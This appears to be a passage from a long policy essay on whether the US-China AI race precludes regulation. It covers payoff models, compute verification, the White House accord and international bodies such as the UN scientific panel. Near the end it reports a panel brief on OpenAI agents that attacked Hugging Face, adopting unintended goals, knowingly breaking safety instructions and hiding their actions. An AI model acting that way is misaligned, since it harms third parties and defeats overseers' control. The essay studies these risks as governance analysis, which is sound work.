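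The Pentagon reasonably worried that a supplier that disapproved of a war could switch off the army's equipment during a battle. French hospitals and Kenyan ministries have the same worry about American AI, but the US government has not usually treated it as a reason for them to avoid American products. The government's argument also resembles the one it used against Kaspersky.

Sinha thinks the blacklisting counts against the theory that Anthropic wants safety rules to control its regulators, since companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. This is only partly convincing, because one department can punish a company while another adopts a policy the company asked for. In November, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, the Commerce Department tightened remote access to chips, as Amodei had recommended.

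The case does show that supporting a country's lead is different from supporting whatever its government does. Anthropic accepted military work and tried to keep two limits on it, even though this did the company considerable harm. But one of the limits was itself based on nationality. As The Next Web describes it, Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans, which would leave the military free to use Claude to surveil everyone else.

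## Does regulating AI at home hand the lead to a rival?

Amodei wants the United States to keep a lead so that its companies have room to slow down, but President Trump thinks slowing down would lose that lead. The day after Amodei's September essay, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, the Associated Press reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

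David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" of China and warned that an "FDA for AI" could make it lose the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. (The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.) In September he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that, unlike in the Cold War, nobody could verify its promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

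People who think AI is dangerous can still make the race argument. ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside* reports that Sacks put Anthropic's Mythos model on the level of a cyber weapon and told CBS News that he wanted to "proceed safely". If AI is very dangerous, a law that binds only American companies still leaves China free to build the same systems a few months later. The danger arrives anyway, and a rival has the technology first. If being first gives a state lasting power over others, Americans lose their security and gain hardly any safety.

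That conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

- Regulation slows development enough to matter.
- The rival will not slow down as well.
- The lead is decisive, so a country that loses it can't easily recover.
- Nobody can check whether a rival that promises restraint is keeping its promise.

### Why two cautious countries might race anyway

Norland and Sudland, the invented countries from the first chapter, can illustrate the argument. Each now chooses between strict safety rules (restraint) and racing. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is for a country. The second column ignores accidents, while the last column subtracts each country's expected losses from AI accidents, which can cross borders.

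| What the countries do | Payoffs without accidents | Expected accident losses | Payoffs with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 0 | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 to the racer, 1 to its rival | 1.5 each | 2.5 to the racer, −0.5 to its rival |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each | 0 each |

Without accidents, Norland should always race. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if Sudland shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if Sudland races. The same is true for Sudland, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If it describes the real world, Trump and Sacks are right that the United States should race whatever China does.

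Accidents change the best choice. If Sudland restrains, Norland now gets 3 by restraining and only 2.5 by racing. If Sudland races, Norland gets 0 by racing and −0.5 by restraining. Each country does best by copying the other, so everything depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that Sudland restrains. Norland's average payoffs are

restraint: 3p − 0.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 0.5

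racing: 2.5p + 0(1 − p) = 2.5p

Restraint is better when p is greater than one half. Norland no longer wants to race if Sudland holds back, but it still races if it thinks Sudland probably will.

The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the table, one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 and a second lowers it by only 0.5 more, so a country whose rival is already racing may feel that most of the damage is done. If two racers instead lowered each country's payoff by 3 in total, both would get −1 from racing together, and Norland would do better to choose restraint, which gives it −0.5, even if Sudland raced. Someone who thinks two hasty developers are far more dangerous than one should therefore favour American restraint regardless of what China does.

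Trump evidently thinks the losses from AI accidents are small. He told the head of Nvidia in September that robots were "not going to be taking over the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Both he and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead, so their disagreement is at least as much about accidents as about China.

### How good would verification have to be?

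Verification could help even in the game without accidents. Suppose both countries have promised restraint and Norland is thinking of cheating. If Sudland catches it, Sudland starts racing at once and each country gets 2. If Sudland notices nothing, Norland gets 4. With a chance d of detection, cheating brings Norland an average of

4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice when the chance of detection is greater than one half. Inspectors who miss four cheats in ten would still deter cheating.

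Inspections would also have to be quick. If Sudland discovers the cheating only halfway through, Norland has already had half the advantage of racing alone, and gets about 3 even when caught. Norland then does better by cheating unless detection is certain. An inspection that takes a year is nearly useless when a lead lasts only months.

The model's numbers are invented, and it leaves out a great deal. Real governments can choose many degrees of caution and change their minds. They also don't fully control their companies, which race against each other at home. The two countries in the table are equal, but in reality the United States has a lead and far more chips. The formal model Sinha described does include such a gap. Neither model includes choices by other countries, which would also suffer from accidents.

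### How the story of a race spread

American companies have had reasons to present AI as a race. Transformer traces the fear of losing that race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman's claim about China was just a sales pitch.

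Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, when California considered a bill requiring safety tests before companies released powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan and used the rivalry to support its requests for data centres and looser copyright rules.

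People have also used the same rivalry to justify opposite policies, so it can't settle much by itself. Biden's officials cited it when they restricted chip exports, while Nvidia and Sacks have argued that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), works on global catastrophic risks and funded some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy. The outlet disclosed this and included those centres in its account.

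Defenders of the race argument in turn accuse safety advocates of self-interest. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would do little to protect them.

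### Does regulation slow developers down?

Abiri calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on a false choice, because good rules can make companies faster. Most of his evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms test products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. Reforms that began in 1992 helped reduce the FDA's median review time for a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it spent clearing data by more than half.

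Most of these cases show that good regulation works better than bad regulation, but Sacks is comparing regulation with very little regulation. Even after its reforms, the FDA takes longer to review a typical drug than Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China, so this example probably supports his argument more than Abiri's.

Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, but its questions were about digital assets, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. He concedes that bad rules cause delay and expense. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law aimed at risky banking, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

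How much a rule delays AI depends largely on when it applies. An auditor can examine a company's controls while the company keeps training models. A review before release delays customers' access to a model, but researchers can work on the next one during the review. A requirement to get permission before training could stop the work itself, so the race argument applies best to this kind of rule.

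In June Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's lead, according to Newsday (2026). A month is a noticeable part of a lead of six to nine months. But as ChinaTalk pointed out, Chinese companies that learn from American releases have to wait too.

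In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus replied in July that China was closing the gap, but not because America regulated AI too much. Trump had repealed Biden's main order on AI a year and a half earlier. This suggests that light regulation is not enough to protect a lead. It doesn't show that strict rules would be harmless, since China might have closed the gap faster under them.

### Six companies promise to police themselves

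On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord is one page long and voluntary. It describes four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises:

- Technical controls monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
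- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

Trump called these standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, was more critical in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, carried by Homeland Security News Wire. The official noted that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. Nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only to promise regular meetings on safety standards.

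The accord also leaves the choice of auditor and testing method open, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These promises are much easier to check than the original page, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

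The Trump administration evidently thinks that American companies can hire auditors and stay ahead of China, which counts against the broad claim that any oversight loses the race. Defenders of that claim can reasonably reply that the accord is light enough to cause almost no delay, while an agency with the power to refuse permission would cause much more. But the dispute is then about how strict the rules should be, and "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't help anyone decide that.

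Sacks prefers to leave caution to the companies. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support their decision to slow down, and that they should "stop pretending" they needed permission. If only one company slows down, the others preserve the American lead, but the total danger hardly falls because they carry on. If the companies slow down together, they may break competition law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Sacks dismisses this legal risk as a pretext for forming a cartel, but a law that applied to every company would avoid it.

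### Is China running the same race?

China's binding rules on what chatbots may say have delayed Chinese products. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they assessed its security. That is about as long as America's lead over China in AI, so Chinese officials will accept a serious delay for something they care about.

But the delay affected a public launch, and Baidu's researchers could keep working on new models. Beijing has also softened its demands to help the industry. In 2023 it dropped a draft rule requiring companies to get a licence before launching any generative AI service, along with an unrealistic demand for accuracy. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. So Chinese developers can't do whatever they like,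 but the rules don't show that China would slow its most advanced research for the sake of safety.

China's national plans are better evidence against an all-out race. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the nation's computing power into one project, as a serious state attempt to build AGI would probably require.

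There are other ways to read this evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and their companies could overtake American ones without a national plan. China's modest goals may also reflect its shortage of chips, in which case they could change once it has more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

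If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, American limits on training the most powerful models would give China less of an advantage than Sacks fears. He has described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". In that contest, price and availability probably matter more than a month's delay in releasing the best American model.

Sacks's claim that China has rejected a slowdown also oversimplifies Chinese opinion. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need to cooperate on AI was growing. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules applied equally to its own companies. That may have been a bargaining position, but if Beijing means it, Washington is using the lack of Chinese restraint as a reason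 not to pass a law that would make such restraint more likely.

Talk about racing can have the reverse effect. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the 2025 AI Action Plan as declaring that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. In the game with accidents, such language lowers each side's estimate of p.

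Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Sacks said that the US and China might agree on cyber standards because neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. This fits with his later doubts about verification, because a country needs little checking to keep a promise that already serves its interests, but much more when breaking the promise would put it ahead.

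### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Abiri's main objection is that leads in AI don't last, so a country that gives up safety rules accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. He says leads shrink because AI becomes cheaper to build, companies release models openly, and researchers take their knowledge to new jobs.

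These figures are old, but in 2026 government testers still measured the gap in months. Sacks concludes from the same short lead that no month can be wasted.

The disagreement is about whether a country can make a lead of a few months permanent. If it can't, falling behind would be temporary, and American companies could catch up by copying Chinese advances, just as Chinese companies have copied American ones. But if AI soon improves itself very quickly, a few months could be decisive. Amodei dates the start of such self-improvement to the summer of 2026, so evidence from 2024 can't rule this out.

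Abiri considers the argument that democracies must build advanced AI first so that it reflects their values. He answers that authoritarian states don't have to build such a system, because they can steal or download one and change it. Meta's LLaMA model, for instance, leaked in March 2023. This is a good argument for protecting models better, but it doesn't show that democracies would be safer in second place.

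Defenders also say that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't reliably fix them. He points to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused their work on recombinant DNA agreed on containment rules and then continued. That precedent supports rules about how to do research. Unlike a ban on training, a rule that kept dangerous models inside the laboratory would meet the defenders' objection.

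The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advances in AI capability build on each other, while safety discoveries spread to everyone. A cautious country would then fund safety research that helps its faster rival. Abiri replies that treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention gave law-abiding countries lasting advantages. This seems the weakest of his answers, since a chemical weapon can't help design a better one.

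Rendall and colleagues think the race itself would be dangerous even for a country that expects to win, because a rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. In that last case, even the government that built the most powerful system would have no more control over it than anyone else.

Their argument about war starts from the difficulty of measuring AI. Governments can't count an advantage in software the way they count missiles, so each of two rivals might believe that it would win a war. A state might also attack early if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some experts, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to keep the submarines hidden. Even so, a mistaken fear could make a government quick to attack during a crisis.

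The political scientist A.F.K. Organski, whom Abiri quotes, argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the strong side doesn't need to fight and the weak side would be foolish to. Supporters of racing can cite this older theory, but it applies to a large and obvious lead, and Sacks describes a lead of six to nine months.

### What inspectors could check

Sacks's claim that nobody can verify China's promises is too broad, because inspectors can check buildings and chips even though they can't see intentions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system of checks based on computing power, because developers have needed enormous amounts of it to train frontier models. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Training runs on the scale Belfield expected by 2030 would be hard to hide, since he thought the largest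 might use tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

| What to check | How inspectors could check it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A registry with a number for each chip, records of each sale and random audits | Smuggling, or chips that a country makes and doesn't register |
| Data centres | Visits, and anonymous reports on how much the chips are working | Undeclared sites, or false reports |
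| Large training runs | Advance notice, compared with the reports from data centres | Training spread over many small sites |
| Small training runs | No reliable method based on computing power | Better algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Copies of a finished model | No reliable method | Anyone with the file can copy it |

Some checks could protect commercial secrets. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

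Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less effective if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. DeepSeek, an example Abiri uses, reportedly spent about $6 million on training a model comparable to one that cost American competitors around $100 million, although its total costs were probably much higher. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would have to lower its threshold as methods improved.

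A promise not to train a model above a certain size is therefore fairly easy to check, provided both governments let inspectors in. A promise to do only safe research is harder to check, because inspectors who count chips can't tell whether a model deceives its users or whether a company ignored a warning from its own staff. Amodei's doubts about verifying a complete pause are easier to accept than Sacks's dismissal of every commitment, because a complete pause would also cover small training runs and new ideas.

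China would have good reason to distrust Belfield's plan. Under it, only countries with an approved system of regulation could import advanced chips, and the United States would lead an allied project to build frontier AI. Agreements with adversaries would come in the project's last phase. Beijing could see the plan as the existing export controls with inspectors added.

### Missiles, germs and models

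Such suspicions helped defeat the first plan for nuclear control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it, believing it would lock in American dominance (Hatz, 2025). Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that a rival will not regard a proposal like the Baruch Plan as fair.

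Later nuclear agreements did better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in countries that have given up the right to these weapons. A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases and watch crews destroy the missiles, so neither government had to rely on the other's word.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Sacks fears China would do the same with an AI agreement. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention. American officials said it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would probably also complain that inspections of their data centres could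 expose their secrets.

A large training run is more like a nuclear programme than a germ laboratory. It needs scarce equipment, and many of the parts have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas Belfield notes that the nuclear goods under international control have between 6 and 59 each. A finished model is more like a germ, since anyone who has it can copy it, and the same model may help a doctor or a terrorist. An agreement on training could therefore rely on inspections, while a ban on possessing dangerous models would depend largely on trust.

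Hatz says the nuclear comparison fails because AI has uses throughout the economy, much of it is hard to detect, and private companies develop it. When the superpowers destroyed missiles, no hospital or bank lost a service it used every day. Governments also agreed on what a missile was, but they have no agreed definition of a dangerous AI model.

The comparison with biological weapons fails for a different reason. Germ weapons are unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, so most governments gave up little by renouncing them. Nearly every government wants AI, so the temptation to cheat would be far stronger, and an AI agreement without inspections would probably fare worse than the Biological Weapons Convention has.

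Timing may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump says the United States is at least a year ahead in AI, so he has little reason to think the United States has reached that point.

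## Can any institution judge AI risk without taking sides?

Inspectors can count chips, but somebody still has to decide which AI systems are too dangerous. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept each other's judgement on that. They might accept the judgement of an outside body if they thought it had nothing to gain.

Five features affect how far rivals can trust such a body: who appoints its members, who funds it, whose models it can examine, who can stop it from publishing, and whether anyone must act on its findings. If nobody has to act on them, governments have little reason to interfere with the body, but also little reason to share secrets with it.

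The table covers five candidates. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel summarise research. A network of government laboratories tests models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in talks with those laboratories. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Whose models | Who can stop publication | Who must act |
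|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers | Britain and a Canadian institute provide the secretariat | None, since the writers review existing research | The chair | Nobody |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The UN's existing budget, plus voluntary gifts | None, for the same reason | The panel itself | Nobody |
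| Testing network | Each government, for its own laboratory | Each government | Open-weight models, and closed ones mostly with the developer's help | Each government, for its own results | Nobody, unless a government makes a rule |
| CnAISDA, as of June 2025 | Existing Chinese institutions make up the network | Unclear | It had no testing role | Unclear | Nobody |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | EU members | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission | The developer, which can face fines |

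### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the report. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent home for it. UK AISI was still providing it in February 2026, together with Mila, a Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

Britain has less control over the text than this suggests. A team of more than 30 people writes a draft, and outside specialists review it. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then comment on it. The rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave Bengio the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. An adviser who still disagreed could have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix.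 In 2026 Bengio and colleagues again had full discretion over the content, so no government could delete a sentence, but this arrangement depends heavily on Bengio himself.

China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States had supported the 2025 edition, but Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to sign the final version. They gave no public reason.

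China's government supported the report and the US government did not. The industry reviewers nevertheless included the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese developer.

Nearly all the writers worked in North America or Europe, although two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask why the people choosing the evidence come mostly from one side, though this imbalance alone doesn't show that they chose it badly.

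The 2026 report also dropped four subjects that the 2025 report had covered: bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. It concentrated instead on risks that arise with the most capable systems. The stated reason was that this would complement the UN panel's broader work. Washington and London had both recently removed bias from their own lists of AI priorities, so the new scope happened to suit them. But the stated reason is sensible, and if anyone hoped the change would keep Washington's support, it failed.

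### Choosing forty scientists

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel through a resolution adopted by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.

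More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. When the General Assembly met to appoint them in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia had voted the same way as Russia and China.

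The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach" and saying the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel can't regulate anything, because its mandate is to assess existing research without prescribing policy. But a scientific report can make later regulation easier, so the American worry has some basis.

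China voted for the panel and then urged the members to make capacity-building a "core issue". That focus would help poor countries, and it also matches what China already offers them.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. Serving in a personal capacity may do little to make members independent if their careers depend on a government or a company. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

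### Independence from governments has a price

Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over how independent the panel should be. The developing countries wanted governments to have a small role in guiding its administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

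The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions its scientists study, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but a full assessment takes six or seven years, by which time a report on AI would be out of date. The AI panel reports every year, but because it doesn't need anyone's approval, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say it never agreed to it.

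The resolution also let the panel write its own rules of procedure. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said that members include a finding only when there is broad scientific consensus. Since the 40 members come from 37 countries, requiring consensus should keep out most national propaganda, but it may also keep out a correct warning that only a minority of scientists accepts.

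Governments have some influence over the panel even though they can't censor it. The panel has no new budget of its own, donors may fund it if they do so publicly, and at a review in 2027 the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it.

The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel can't help the United States and China decide what human involvement in military decisions should mean, though it can study an agent that escapes from a company's test.

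### An American accident before a UN panel

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first single-subject brief, on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

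The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but said the uncertainty did not justify assuming that people would keep control.

The panel defined loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, since it doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Its definition covers any case where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that ignores its operators for a weekend before somebody shuts it down might count under the panel's definition but not the Safety Report's. Bengio leads both groups, so the difference probably has nothing to do with national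 interests. His leading both also makes any agreement between them weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them.

The panel said in its brief that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". But it released the brief as an advance, unedited version, and Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Governments may want to wait for a fuller review before relying on its broadest claims.

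The panel's choice of an American company for its first brief doesn't show bias, since the accident was serious and public. A less obvious problem is that the members work from existing research and can't demand a company's logs, so a company could make itself look safe by withholding information. Because Chinese developers publish less about safety than American ones do, a panel that treats all the available evidence equally may still find more American failures.

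### The laboratories that test models

Most governments can't evaluate the most advanced AI systems themselves and depend on a few governments that have laboratories. In July the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that many countries lack this capacity. It also wrote that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

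The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have piloted joint tests using software from Britain and Singapore (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

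China is not a member. Working together helps the laboratories catch each other's mistakes, but it doesn't help much with a bias they all share. If every tester regards Chinese models as foreign, nobody may ask why the political questions cover only China's propaganda. Beijing can also dismiss the results as the work of its rivals.

### China's counterpart does not test

China launched CnAISDA in February 2025 and described it as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly served to represent China in international discussions about AI, and that it also advised the government. But as of June 2025 it didn't seem set up to test frontier models independently, as the British and American institutes do.

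The association is a coalition of existing research institutions, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who advises the International AI Safety Report. Singer and colleagues found the leaders' claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship was unclear.

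Its English name puts safety first, while its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The difference may reflect each audience's priorities rather than an intent to deceive, since foreign institutes wanted a partner on safety and Chinese officials wanted economic growth.

CnAISDA's limited role makes it harder to blame China's absence from the network on one side. CnAISDA produces no test results, so laboratories that meet to compare results have less to gain from working with it. Other Chinese bodies do test models, including the state institute CAICT, which also published voluntary safety commitments in 2024 that 17 companies signed. CAICT might be a better partner for the network's technical work, but the other members would have to accept results that don't name the models tested.

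### What rivals could research together

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research two rivals could share without harming themselves. They judge each area by four risks:

- The research could make the world's most capable AI more capable still.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
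- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

One comparison of four areas found that verification and written protocols would be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but it did not rank the areas further.

| Area | What rivals might share | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | A hidden flaw could let one state fake compliance, or inspectors could learn about a data centre's security | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
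| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | States could steer the standards towards their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Software or computing power for safety research | The rival could use it to build stronger models | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | Test questions, and methods for finding the limits of a model's ability | The methods could improve the rival's models or reveal weapons secrets | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

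Sharing evaluation methods with a rival is risky because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques the tester discovers can also help the rival improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

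Verification usually carries less of this risk because the inspector only confirms what the other side has already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

A country that is ahead may even give safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The Americans gained because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed them. The early designs were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method that stops AI agents from copying themselves might meet the same conditions, but much safety research produces methods that also make agents better at following complicated orders, and those would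 not.

None of the paper's 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have ranked verification as riskier, because China has fewer advanced chips and might not want Americans to know how many it has. Bucknall and colleagues also assessed only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits to later work, so a protocol that is safe to share by their assessment could still be useless.

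Even so, the ranking points to a real difficulty. A neutral judge would be most useful for evaluating whether a model can help make weapons or break into networks, but states have the strongest reasons to keep those evaluations secret.

### What unofficial talks have produced

Track II dialogues, such as those between Brookings and Tsinghua, are unofficial talks between experts from rival states who have access to their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese academics, who have issued several joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, they singled out verification as a subject for joint research, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues chose to study it.

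The participants can agree more easily than diplomats because their agreements don't bind anyone. A joint statement therefore shows that some well-informed people in both countries agree about a danger, but not that either government shares their view.

Far more contact happens through ordinary research than through these meetings. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

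The clearest institutional result of such contacts may be CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts later attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction, which helped make safety a respectable subject in Beijing. The government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. But people who sincerely fear a catastrophe now have an official platform, which would be useful to any government that wanted to talk to them.

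### A proposal for a stronger UN

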